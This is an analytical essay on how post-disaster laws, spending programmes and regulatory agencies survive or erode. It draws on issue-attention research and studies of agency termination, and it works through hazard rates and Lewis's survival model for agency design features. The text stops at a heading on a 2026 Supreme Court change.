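# Institutional design features that make post-disaster rules last

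## What it takes for a post-disaster rule to last

Post-disaster rules are the laws, regulations and standards that governments adopt in response to a catastrophe, such as an oil spill, a reactor accident or a banking collapse. In 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, the US Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. In 2010, two years after the height of a financial crisis, it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation. Legislators tend to write such rules quickly, while voters are paying attention. The rules then have to work for decades after that attention has mostly faded, under governments that had no part in writing them and may dislike them.

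Durability is how long a rule stays in force and is actually enforced. A law can remain on the statute book for years after inspections have stopped. Durability depends partly on elections and luck, but a drafter can choose who enforces the rule, how it is funded, whether it expires, and who would be worse off if it were repealed.

### Why the rules arrive in a rush

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs 1972) gives the standard account of public attention, an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, some experts worry about a problem but few other people notice it. In the second, a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that government can soon fix the problem. In the third, people learn what a fix would require, including what they would have to give up themselves. One of Downs's examples is smog, much of which comes from cars that millions of people want to keep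 driving. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged and others find the subject threatening or dull, and by then a different problem has usually emerged. In the last stage, the issue remains in "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals.

Downs thought only some problems were likely to go through this cycle. These problems directly hurt a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and offer nothing exciting to look at once the crisis is over. Most industrial hazards fit that description fairly well. Journalists speed up the cycle. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), observed that reporters move on to fresher stories unless new events hold their attention, and that the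 public follows.

Political scientists call the triggering disaster a focusing event. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied four kinds (earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents) to find out why some change policy and others don't. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) compares Birkland's account with Downs's. Both describe a sudden jump in concern followed by a decline, but in Birkland's account the jump can leave lasting institutions behind. For instance, the Exxon Valdez spill broke a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution law. The chance to change policy is short, lasting roughly as long as the public and the press are occupied with the disaster and the recovery.

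Drafters hurry because they expect to lose the votes, and they may also be legislating before anyone has felt the costs. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noted that Downs left it unclear whether the public learns the costs before or after the government acts, and argued that the order matters a great deal. If the public learns them afterwards, an agency or programme already exists, and someone has to abolish it.

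Disasters do not reliably produce rules. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared 85 countries between 2007 and 2015, using each government's own scores for its progress on 22 measures to reduce disaster risk. Countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe natural hazards did not improve more than the rest; the relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Self-reported scores on floods and storms may be a poor guide to how a legislature reacts to one shocking industrial accident. Still, DeLeo and colleagues, writing about disasters in general, also say that many lead to no real change and that some of the laws that do follow just send more money to existing programmes.

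### Repeal and erosion

A rule can fail in two ways, which call for different defences. One is repeal, the formal removal of a rule, or the abolition of a body, by a new law or order. For example, a legislature might ban ships from carrying a certain chemical into port after a harbour explosion kills 200 people. Eight years later, a new majority might pass a one-line act removing the ban.

A rule erodes when it is weakened without being repealed. Suppose the ban stays, but the new government cuts the number of harbour inspectors from forty to six, leaves the chief inspector's post vacant and exempts the two largest shipping companies. The chemical returns to the harbour even though the text of the law hasn't changed.

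Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, note that new office-holders can repeal a law, deny it resources, or pass other measures that make it ineffective. One of their cases is the American Tax Reform Act of 1986, which closed many tax loopholes. Congress added new loopholes over the years, rather than restoring the old system all at once, until little of the reform's original principle remained.

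A law can also have little effect from the start if it depends on detailed rules that nobody has written yet. By the first anniversary of Dodd-Frank, regulators had missed 104 of its deadlines for writing such rules, according to *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation*, The Regulatory Review's summary of work by the legal scholar Roberta Romano.

Whether an institution has lasted also depends on which part of it was meant to last. Downs claimed that the institutions governments create at the peak of concern "almost always persist", and gave as an example the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran most of President Johnson's anti-poverty programmes. The Nixon administration tried to dismantle the office in 1973, the year after Downs wrote, and only partly succeeded. The Reagan administration abolished it in 1981, by then under another name, and moved its work into a larger department,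 where most of the programmes continued. Peters and Hogwood would call this a succession, in which a new organisation replaces the old one, rather than a termination, in which nothing does. The difference may have been slight for the agency's staff, but it is large for a drafter. Most of what a drafter wanted would have survived if the purpose was to keep certain programmes running, but not if it was to have an independent agency for the poor.

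### Five devices, and why none of them is a lock

Drafters who worry about later governments have five main devices to consider.

- A standing agency is a permanent public body with its own staff and the legal power to enforce the rule.
- A trust fund is a government account that receives earmarked income and pays only for a stated purpose.
- A sunset clause ends a law or body on a set date unless the legislature renews it.
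- A treaty commits several countries to the same rule, so that a government which drops it breaks a promise to the others.
- A self-regulatory body is an organisation that an industry sets up and pays for, to set and check its members' standards.

A sunset clause makes a rule easier to lose, but drafters sometimes accept one in exchange for votes or because they are not sure the rule is right.

All five face what political scientists call the commitment problem. A majority that can repeal a rule can usually also repeal whatever protects it. Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that a sovereign who can make and unmake laws can escape any law by unmaking it. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) uses this point to criticize a large modern literature that treats courts, central banks and independent agencies as the answer. Handing a decision to such a body works only if the people in charge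 still want what the original majority wanted, and if the body is harder to get rid of than the policy would have been. Levinson complains that most writers simply assume the second condition.

A party that loses power cannot always preserve its influence through the courts. The Federalist Party tried to do this when it lost power in the United States in 1801, but the incoming Republican majority repealed the Judiciary Act that the Federalists had just passed and began impeaching Federalist judges.

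A legislature cannot protect its law from repeal by declaring it permanent. American law has long held that legislatures may not pass unrepealable statutes, as *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs 2015) explains. A constitutional amendment would bind later majorities more tightly, but few coalitions can get one adopted.

There are roughly four ways to make a rule harder to repeal or erode. One is to give people more to lose if the rule changes. Levinson stresses investments that have value only under the existing arrangement, such as contacts, expertise and a reputation with a particular regulator. People build these up over the years, so resistance to change tends to grow as the arrangement ages.

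A drafter can also add veto points, which are people or bodies that must consent before the law can change. A minister can withdraw a guideline alone, but repealing a US federal statute takes both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature.

Lawmakers can also change the default, which is what happens to the rule if nobody acts. An agency funded by a permanent levy keeps its income in a year when the legislature ignores it, and an opponent who wants to cut off its funding has to pass a law.

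Finally, a rule can last by creating its own defenders. No special legal barrier protects Social Security, the American public pension programme. Levinson and Sachs attribute its survival to the supporters it mobilised. Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment, as opposed to formal entrenchment, which works through legal obstacles. They think politicians use the two more or less interchangeably.

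A preamble announcing that the rule shall stand for all time does none of these things, and the drafter can leave it out.

Good design makes a rule more likely to last but cannot guarantee it. Patashnik and Zelizer are sceptical of what political scientists call "deck stacking", where the winners of a vote design procedures to favour their side later. The losers often get some of their preferences into the same law, and coalitions change after enactment in ways the drafters did not foresee.

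### What happens if nobody acts

The default deserves more attention than the other three. If attention fades, as Downs argues, then in most years nobody with power will be thinking about the rule. An ordinary statute stays in force through those years without further action. Repealing it would take up legislative time and earn little credit, because voters have forgotten it. A rule that needs renewed votes or new money is in a worse position, because its supporters have to assemble a majority again after the disaster has left the news.

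The hypothesis is that fading attention tends to protect rules that stay in force by default and to endanger rules that expire unless renewed.

Peters and Hogwood found some early support for Downs's idea that an issue never quite returns to obscurity once government has taken it up. They used the official manual of the United States government to code 2,071 organisational changes (new bodies, replacements and abolitions) between 1933 and 1982. Activity in each policy area peaked with public concern or just after it, then fell, but not to its earlier level. In the areas where they could compare the two periods, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. This is weaker evidence about durability, because a reorganisation that guts an agency counts as activity just as one that strengthens it does.

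There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Patashnik and Zelizer point out that ordinary citizens may lose interest in a reform just as the organised groups who lost money from it prepare to fight it again. Voters' neglect could help an industry quietly win an exemption. They also expect opponents to use a law's crisis origins against it. After ten years of a rising stock market, for example, a bank lobbyist can describe Dodd-Frank as a response to a long-ago crash.

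Many rules have two defaults. The statute stays in force unless legislators repeal it, but funding for inspectors' salaries lapses unless they renew it each year. If the hypothesis is right, neglect should rarely lead to the repeal of such laws but should often erode their enforcement. The hypothesis would be less plausible if laws with sunset clauses lasted as long as laws without them, or if agencies on annual budgets kept their funding as well as agencies with their own income.

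### Putting a number on lasting

Comparing rules of different ages requires a common measure. The hazard rate is the chance that a rule that exists at the start of a year ends during that year. The survival probability is the chance that it still exists after a given number of years. If the hazard rate is 3 per cent every year, a rule has a 97 per cent chance of surviving any one year, a 74 per cent chance (0.97 to the power of ten) of lasting ten years, and a 40 per cent chance of lasting thirty.

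| Hazard rate (per year) | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 74 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 60 per cent | 21 per cent |

Small differences in a rule's annual chance of ending add up to large ones over the decades between rare disasters. If a certain kind of accident happens about once in thirty years, a rule with a 3 per cent chance of ending each year will more likely than not be gone before the next one.

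The same arithmetic applies to renewals. If a law lapses every five years unless the legislature renews it, it must win six votes in a row to continue past its thirtieth year. If each vote has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the chance of winning all six is 53 per cent. This is equivalent to a hazard rate of about 2 per cent a year, not counting the risk of repeal between renewals.

The table assumes that the risk stays constant, but real risks change with age and with elections. Patashnik and Zelizer cite an estimate for American spending programmes of 1 per cent a year in the first decade, declining slowly after that. The date of a repeal is also much easier to record than the date on which enforcement became a formality, so a survival probability that counts only repeals will overstate durability, perhaps by a lot.

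### Lasting is not the same as being good

A mistaken rule can last too. Levinson accepts that binding future governments is useful when today's decision is better than what they would decide, or when constant reversals would do more damage than either policy. But a commitment can also let one group impose its preferences on everyone who comes after.

Rules written after a disaster are especially prone to error because legislators act before they know what went wrong. Romano's example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of corporate accounting scandals. Romano argues that its corporate governance requirements came from older proposals with little research behind them, that legislators presented them as tailor-made for the crisis, and that they stayed in force despite high costs and no visible benefit. Romano concludes that crisis laws should expire unless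 legislators renew them, rather than stay in force until repealed.

Making the enforcing body hard to remove and the technical requirements easy to revise may partly avoid the dilemma. Levinson argues that decision-making structures tend to become more firmly rooted than the particular policies they produce, which gives some reason to think this design is feasible. The drawback is that an easy procedure for correcting requirements can also be used to weaken them.

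## How long laws, programmes and agencies usually survive

A drafter estimating how long a rule will last can start by looking at how long similar rules have lasted. Researchers have measured this for several kinds of American rules and institutions. Their results differ widely, and much of the difference comes from what each researcher counted as surviving. Nearly four in five state policies that voters narrowly approved were still in force a century later, while more than half of the federal agencies created after the Second World War were gone by 1997.

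### State policies that barely passed

The effect of passing a law is hard to measure, because laws that pass tend to be popular and might have come into force sooner or later anyway. Many US states let citizens vote directly on proposed laws in referendums. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, addressed the problem by comparing measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. A measure that wins 50.5 per cent of the vote probably had about as much support as one that wins 49.5 per cent, and luck largely decides which one passes. If the narrow winners are much more likely than the narrow losers to be law decades later, the vote itself probably made the difference.

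Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies that came to a vote after 1900 and passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). After 100 years, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, against just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed later, usually within the first few years or decades. After that, the gap closed much more slowly.

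The survival rate of about 80 per cent over a century, which means losing roughly 0.2 per cent of policies a year on average, is the better guide to whether an existing law will last. The 40-point gap matters more when deciding whether to fight for a law now, since a proposal that fails today may pass later.

Post-disaster laws rarely pass by narrow margins (the Senate passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 99 votes to 0), so evidence from close referendums may not apply to them. Freitas-Groff checked this in two ways. The results looked similar in states where a measure needs more than a simple majority. In a simulation of measures with over 55 per cent support, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because popular measures that fail at first often pass later. Losing a vote today therefore matters less for popular measures, but this doesn't imply that popular laws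 are easier to repeal.

Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums. In Congress, though, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, and something similar happened with taxes. Policies that legislators can adjust by degrees may therefore be less persistent than policies they must accept or reject whole. The evidence is only suggestive, but it is relevant to a drafter choosing between a ban and a numerical limit.

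### Does fading attention explain it?

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that an issue usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back towards normal, and few people bother to reopen the question, whichever way the vote went. Stanford IRISS, a social science institute, describes this as "time-varying political interest". The explanation is close to the hypothesis that fading attention protects whatever stays in force by default.

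If that is right, policies that people care about in ordinary years should be less persistent, because someone is more likely to raise them again. Freitas-Groff found this pattern, though the differences were not dramatic. Passing a measure had a less lasting effect when the measure had received more news coverage before the election cycle or directly affected more people.

He also tested some rival explanations. Neither a five-point rating of each policy's importance nor official forecasts of its effect on the budget predicted persistence, which counts against the idea that policies last because they are too trivial for anyone to repeal. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger. He also found no evidence that voters came to like policies after living with them, or that policies built up their own support. This casts some doubt on the idea of policy feedback,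 although an average over hundreds of policies leaves room for exceptions such as Social Security.

The evidence on attention is weaker than the evidence on persistence. Chance more or less determined which close measures passed, but not which ones newspapers covered. Heavily covered measures may also be ones on which people disagree more deeply, and that disagreement alone could bring them back to the ballot. Still, the results fit the hypothesis when they could have contradicted it.

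Freitas-Groff's research on policy survival applies to disaster laws, with one complication. Regulated companies stay interested after the public loses interest, and they can ask for exemptions without a referendum. Freitas-Groff counts a policy as surviving if some version of it is still in force, so a law with a dozen new exemptions could still count.

### Spending programmes

A law may also set up a programme that needs money to continue, such as grants for flood defences or training for fire crews. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked spending on 2,059 federal domestic programmes. It found that programmes were more likely to end or shrink as the party balance in Congress moved away from what it had been when they were created, and it rejected the common view that such programmes are practically everlasting.

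This result is a useful check on the referendum findings. Legislators regularly revisit a programme's funding, so a new majority has regular chances to cut it. Even so, Patashnik and Zelizer cite a yearly risk of only 1 per cent for young programmes.

### Are agencies immortal?

Political scientists long assumed that government agencies almost never disappear. The best-known evidence came from Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which compared lists of the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Of the 421 agencies listed, only 27 had disappeared by 1973.

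*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) pointed out that this method misses many deaths. An agency that Congress created in 1935 and abolished in 1950 appears on neither list. Using all 421 agencies as the base for a death rate is also misleading, because every agency on the 1973 list was alive in 1973. Only the 175 agencies on the 1923 list could be counted as deaths. Twenty-seven of them died, which is 15 per cent over fifty years, or about 0.3 per cent a year. This is still very low, but some of those agencies were already old in 1923 and had presumably survived the years in which weaker ones disappeared.

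Lewis instead tracked agencies from their creation, using the same official government manual as Peters and Hogwood. He found 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory commissions, educational and research institutions, and bodies shared with other countries. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent.

An agency created in 1995 had only two years in which to end, so neither percentage is a survival probability. Dividing the number of endings by the total years the agencies were observed gives a better measure. Lewis's data contain 6,550 such agency-years, which gives an average hazard rate of 3.8 per cent a year. If the risk were constant, 68 per cent of agencies would last ten years and 31 per cent thirty.

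### What Lewis counts as a death

The work of many agencies that Lewis counts as terminated continued after they ended. Lewis treats an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. An agency that only changed its name, or moved intact into a larger department, counts as surviving.

An agency can end while its work continues. In 1995, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and road haulage, and created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out its remaining functions. The commission had ended by Lewis's definition, but some of the regulation continued. Similarly, the government replaced four separate law enforcement agencies with the Drug Enforcement Administration and continued to enforce drug laws.

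The Bureau of Mines is a closer parallel for someone drafting disaster rules. Congress created it in 1910 after a series of deadly coal mine explosions, and a new Republican majority voted to close it in 1995. As with the Office of Economic Opportunity, much of its work continued elsewhere. Another agency had already been inspecting mines for more than twenty years, and the bureau's safety research moved to a third.

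Lewis argues that reorganisations matter even when the functions continue. An agency's place in the government and the number of political appointees in it affect who can influence its decisions. A safety inspectorate that becomes a small office in a ministry for industrial growth may keep all its legal duties but carry them out differently. Lewis's total of 251 terminations therefore combines real losses with changes in little more than name.

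### Who is in power, and how old the agency is

Political turnover was one of the main causes of termination in Lewis's data. An agency's hazard rate, or its risk of termination at a given time, was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from the party opposed to the one that held the White House when the agency was created. For example, an agency with a 2 per cent yearly risk under a president from the same party would have a risk of about 3.3 per cent under one from the opposing party. Its chance of surviving eight years would fall from 85 per cent to 76 per cent.

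The hazard rate was also about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency, since two branches that both oppose an agency can agree to abolish it more easily than two that disagree. The rate rose most, more than tripling, for agencies that were created under one party's full control and later faced the other party's full control. A new majority in the House of Representatives made no clear difference by itself.

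Creating an agency by statute, which adds veto points, roughly halved its risk of termination compared with creating it by executive action. Kaufman had found no difference between the two kinds of agency, but his lists contained few terminations from which to infer causes.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004) used the same data in *Political Learning from Rare Events* to study how an agency's risk of termination changes as it ages. Anthony Downs had argued in 1967 that agencies are weakest at birth and become safer as they build ties with the people they serve. Theories about how politicians protect agencies imply instead that an agency is safest at first, while its creators are still in office, and becomes more vulnerable as they leave.

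Carpenter and Lewis thought both were wrong. In their model, politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare bad events, such as a scandal or a safety failure. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait until they have enough evidence. Few agencies should therefore be closed in their first year. The risk of closure then rises as evidence comes in, and falls once the worst agencies have gone and the rest have avoided serious trouble.

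The sample excluded temporary agencies and a few wrongly classified bodies. Of the 398 agencies left, 227 had ended. An agency's risk of ending started low, peaked at about five years and then declined unevenly. The timing of the peak is uncertain, as the study's fitted curves put it between five and twelve years and its conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate. In the analysis with the fewest assumptions about the shape of the curve, the highest risk within the first decade was at ages two and five, when it was about twice that of agencies more than twenty years old. The risk was lower in the first year than in the fifth, but the statistical evidence for that difference was weak.

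The pattern fits the learning model but doesn't prove it. Carpenter and Lewis controlled for changes of party, so the next election alone doesn't explain the early peak. They did not test whether terminations follow visible failures, but one case suggests that some do. In 1989, after hundreds of American savings banks had failed, Congress abolished their supervisor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, and divided its duties among other bodies. One of these, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was supposed to prevent another crisis, and Congress abolished it too in the Dodd-Frank Act, after the 2008 financial crisis.

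Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were safer when the government was running large deficits. Closing an agency costs money in the short term, for severance pay and relocation, and its programmes often continue elsewhere, although politicians usually justify abolitions as a way to save money. When Republicans proposed abolishing the Department of Energy, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress in 1996 that most of the department's programmes would continue anyway. The deficit result became weaker when Carpenter and Lewis allowed for the number of new agencies created each year. It also does not cover budgets, and a government short of money might keep an agency open but halve its staff.

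### Why the numbers differ

The studies track different things, and a single post-disaster reform can contain all of them. Suppose a country responds to a chemical explosion with a law limiting storage near houses, a grant programme for local fire services and a new Chemical Safety Agency. Nine years later, the storage limit is still in force and the grant programme is still spending money, but a government merges the agency into the environment ministry, renames it and changes some of its duties. Lewis would count the agency as terminated, while Berry, Burden and Howell would count the programme as surviving, and Freitas-Groff would count the storage limit as surviving.

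| What the researcher followed | Whose data | Rough risk of ending, per year |
|---|---|---|
| State policies that narrowly passed | Freitas-Groff | 0.2 per cent, averaged over 100 years |
| Agencies that already existed in 1923 | Kaufman | 0.3 per cent, averaged over 50 years |
| Federal spending programmes | Estimate cited by Patashnik and Zelizer | 1 per cent in the first decade |
| Non-temporary agencies created from 1946 | Carpenter and Lewis | 3.6 per cent, averaged over all ages |

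The policy and agency figures in the table are losses divided by time, so they don't show how the rate changes with age. They are good enough to show that named agencies ended more than ten times as often as state policies. Part of this gap is probably due to the difference between federal and state government, and part to many agencies having begun with an executive order. But much of it must come from the definitions, because a government can reorganise its agencies without deciding to abandon what they do.

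Carpenter and Lewis also list a median survival time of 12 years, which seems too short, because at an annual risk of 3.6 per cent it would take about 19 years for half the agencies to disappear. The median probably counts agencies that still existed in 1997 as if they had ended that year. A drafter who quotes 12 years as a typical lifespan would be too pessimistic.

### How far the figures apply to disaster rules

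Nearly all of this evidence is American. The United States has unusually many veto points, which makes statutes hard to repeal. In a parliamentary system where one party holds a majority, a new government can change a statute much more quickly, so the American figures may overstate how long laws last there. Freitas-Groff's foreign referendums ease this concern somewhat, but governments may find it more embarrassing to repeal a law that voters approved directly than one passed by a parliament.

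None of the studies isolates rules that followed a disaster. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence across policy topics but had too few cases to tell whether a particular area, such as pollution regulation, was different. Disaster laws could last longer or shorter than others. They start with more public support than most laws, and they lose attention faster. They are also more likely to contain mistakes, which gives later governments better reasons to change them. Without data on disaster laws, the general rates are a reasonable starting point, but the uncertainty is large in both directions.

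A bigger problem is that none of these researchers measured enforcement. They recorded only whether something still existed in law, in a budget or in a government manual. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that an agency can be dead in practice if its budget is cut far enough, and mention the Interstate Commerce Commission as an arguable case. They leave such cases out, arguing that they are rare and often lead to formal termination anyway. But they give no count to show that such cases are rare, and their argument covers only agencies reduced almost to nothing. An inspectorate losing a third of its inspectors is a more ordinary event, and none of these datasets would record it.

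### The first ten years

A drafter can be fairly confident that the text of a law will still be there in ten years. Formal repeal is uncommon, and it should become less likely as the public moves on. This suggests spending less effort on clauses that forbid or discourage repeal, and more on guarding against what a hostile government could do without repealing the law.

The agency is at greater risk. At a loss rate of 3.6 per cent a year, about 31 per cent of agencies would be gone within a decade. Agencies with their own statute should last longer. They made up about half of the agency-years in the data, so if their risk was half that of the others, it was roughly 2.4 per cent a year, and about 22 per cent of them would be gone after ten years. That risk is high enough to plan for. The law can, for instance, give the duties to the agency "or its successor", so that another body takes them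 on if the agency is merged.

The drafter should also expect people unfriendly to the agency to run it at some point. Agencies in Lewis's data spent about 46 per cent of their years under a president from the other party, and any ten-year period contains at least two presidential elections. If the risk does peak around the fifth year, the agency will be most at risk when the disaster is no longer in the news and the people who wrote the law may have left office. It should have finished its detailed rules and put its inspectors to work well before then. Some regulators that missed their Dodd-Frank deadlines were still writing rules when they reached that stage.

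## Setting up an agency that is hard to abolish

A safety law needs somebody to enforce it, and agencies seem to end much more often than laws do. A president who dislikes an agency can reorganise it, cut its budget request, appoint friendly leaders or dismiss unfriendly ones. The law that creates the agency can restrict each of these powers. Political scientists call such restrictions insulation. In the United States, a drafter has five main choices.

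- Congress can create the agency by statute, or the president can create it by executive order.
- The agency can have a single head, or a commission whose members vote on its decisions.
- Its leaders can serve fixed terms, or stay for as long as the president wants them. Congress has often combined fixed terms with for-cause removal protection, which allows dismissal only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty.
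- The law can require party balance, for example by allowing no more than three of five commissioners to come from the same party.
- The agency can send its budget request through the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, which may change the request before Congress sees it. Congress can exempt an agency from this review, or tell it to send the same request to both at once.

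### Why legislators insulate agencies

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) describes Terry Moe's theory that a coalition insulates an agency because it expects to lose power. In this theory, interest groups give the coalition less credit for a policy that the next government can undo, so the coalition tries to make the policy hard for its successors to undo.

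Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argue that insulating an agency from political interference makes agreement on a law possible. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president would all prefer a stricter law on storing explosives. The House suspects that the president will later tell the agency to enforce it leniently against favoured companies, and has little reason to trust a promise not to. If the law spells out what the agency must do and how, the president has less room to interfere, and the House can vote for it. A drafter who is short of votes may therefore be able to offer insulation as a concession, regardless of who is likely to win the next election.

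Lewis notes that both theories face the commitment problem, since a new majority can also remove the insulation. He answers that Congress rarely wants to abolish an agency whose decisions it can accept. The views of the middle member of Congress change slowly, while a new president may want the opposite of what the last one wanted. An agency under the president's control changes direction with each new president, and may eventually move so far from what Congress wants that Congress wants to abolish it. An insulated agency stays closer to what Congress wants.

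Insulating agencies from politics can also make policy harder to coordinate. As a senator in the late 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways, because "transportation should be no political football". As president a few years later, he complained that transport policy was fragmented and incoherent, and came to support a single department of transport. Post-disaster agencies can cause the same problem, since a new safety agency usually joins several older ones that already regulate the same industry.

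### Which features went with longer lives

Lewis tested these features on 416 federal agencies, using largely the same data as his earlier study of terminations. As in that study, an agency could count as ended even if another body took over its work. He estimated how each feature was related to an agency's lifetime while holding the others constant. He treated agencies that still existed in 1997 as having lasted at least until then.

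Among the features a drafter can still choose, exemption from normal budget-office review made the largest difference. Exempt agencies had an estimated chance of nearly 60 per cent of surviving fifty years, compared with 20 per cent for other agencies. Party balance more than doubled the chance. Fixed terms made less difference: the chance was about 35 per cent with them and 25 per cent without. Creation by statute added 10 to 15 percentage points to the chance of surviving fifteen years and 20 to 30 points to the chance of surviving fifty.

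With other features held constant, an agency with a single head was about three times as likely to survive fifty years as a commission. Lewis suggests that commissions are easier targets because a long series of official reports had criticised them as slow, inefficient and unable to plan. Commissions tend to look durable in practice because most agencies with fixed terms or party balance are commissions, and having both protections more than offsets the disadvantage of being a commission.

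Regulators were also more likely to survive than other agencies, with a 48 per cent chance of lasting fifty years against 25 per cent.

For most of the period from 1945 to 1984, presidents could submit plans to reorganise or abolish agencies, and the plans took effect unless Congress stopped them. Congress exempted some agencies from this power. The exemption had an enormous estimated effect on agency survival, but only one exempt agency ended, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The presidential power has since lapsed, so the exemption is now mostly of historical interest.

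The budget result calls for caution despite its size, because only 39 agencies were exempt from normal review and most of them were nothing like a safety regulator. Lewis lists mainly government corporations, such as the passenger railway Amtrak, and bodies that work for Congress or the courts, such as the Congressional Budget Office. Only seven, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission, had an exemption written into their own statutes. Those seven are the closest comparison for a new regulator with a bypass clause, but they are too few to show much by themselves.

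### A worked example

Lewis published his model's coefficients, so a drafter can compare designs directly. The model assumes that the logarithm of an agency's lifetime follows a bell curve (a log-normal distribution). Adding up the coefficients for a design gives the centre of that curve, u. The median life, the age by which half of such agencies would have ended, is e to the power of u.

The starting value is 2.26. Creation by statute adds 0.49, being a regulator adds 0.94, fixed terms of office add 0.43 and party balance adds 1.16. Having a commission subtracts 0.69. The table sets every other term in the model to zero.

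| Design | Sum | Median life | Chance of lasting 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-regulatory body with one head, created by executive order | 2.26 | 10 years | 21 per cent |
| Regulator with one head, created by statute | 2.26 + 0.49 + 0.94 = 3.69 | 40 years | 58 per cent |
| The same regulator run by a commission | 3.69 − 0.69 = 3.00 | 20 years | 39 per cent |
| The same commission with fixed terms and party balance | 3.00 + 0.43 + 1.16 = 4.59 | 98 years | 80 per cent |

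Calculating the last column also requires sigma, the spread of the curve, which is 1.39. The chance of surviving t years is 1 − Φ((ln t − u) / 1.39), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For the statutory regulator with one head, u is 3.69. Since ln 30 is 3.40, the value for thirty years is (3.40 − 3.69) / 1.39, or −0.21. About 42 per cent of the curve lies below that value, so the chance of surviving thirty years is 58 per cent.

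The model is better for ranking designs than for predicting how long an agency will last, so the 98-year median is not a figure to plan on. Lewis's data cover only 52 years, and the estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape for decades beyond that. Adding an exemption from budget-office review (1.41) would raise the median to about 400 years, which is longer than the United States has existed.

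Even the ranking is uncertain in places. The coefficient for fixed terms has a standard error of 0.33, so the data are compatible with fixed terms doing anything from slightly shortening an agency's life to nearly tripling it. Party balance seems to account for most of the difference in lifespan. A commission with fixed terms but no party balance has a median lifespan of 31 years, below the 40 years of a single-headed regulator with neither. A single-headed agency with a fixed term has a median of 62 years, but only eleven agencies in the data had that combination.

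### Do popular agencies simply get better designs?

Insulated agencies may last longer because of the subjects they handle rather than their structure. Congress required party balance on the Federal Election Commission, for instance, presumably because neither party would let the other supervise elections alone. Both parties would have reasons to keep such a body whatever its structure, so copying that structure for a chemical safety regulator might achieve nothing.

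To address this objection, Lewis controlled for whether an agency regulated, judged disputes or sold services, whether it was large or temporary, and whether different parties held Congress and the presidency when it was created. In other versions he added the size of the majority, the distance between the president's views and those of the House, and the year of creation. The results held up, but he had no measure of how much support an agency had among the people it served, which is what the objection is about.

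The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Legislators insulate an agency when they expect a hostile president, so insulated agencies may start with more powerful enemies than other agencies do. A comparison that ignores this difference would understate how much insulation helps.

Part of the budget exemption's apparent effect on survival may just be the result of long life. Some agencies obtained their exemption years after their creation, and Lewis could not tell which. An agency has to survive for a while before it can receive a late exemption.

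His explanation for the pattern is also partly an assumption. He had no way to measure agencies' decisions, so he assumed that insulated agencies stay closer to Congress. Fixed terms and party balance do not make abolition legally harder, so if agencies with these features last longer, the reason is probably something about how they behave. This is a good indirect argument for his explanation, but it depends on the two features having caused the longer lives.

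The effect of statutory creation is the most believable. The extra veto points are an obvious mechanism, and 42 per cent of the agencies were created by statute, so the estimate doesn't depend on a few cases. Party balance is promising, but only 23 agencies had it. Fixed terms look weak even without the statistical doubts. Lewis cites a study by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast which found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board, whose members serve fixed terms, by filling seats as they fell vacant.

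Design features cannot save an agency that Congress has turned against. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes, was an independent commission with fixed terms and party balance, but it closed in 1985 after both parties decided that airlines should set their own fares.

### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

Lewis's data cover a period when Congress could stop a president from dismissing commissioners at will. That power came from *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

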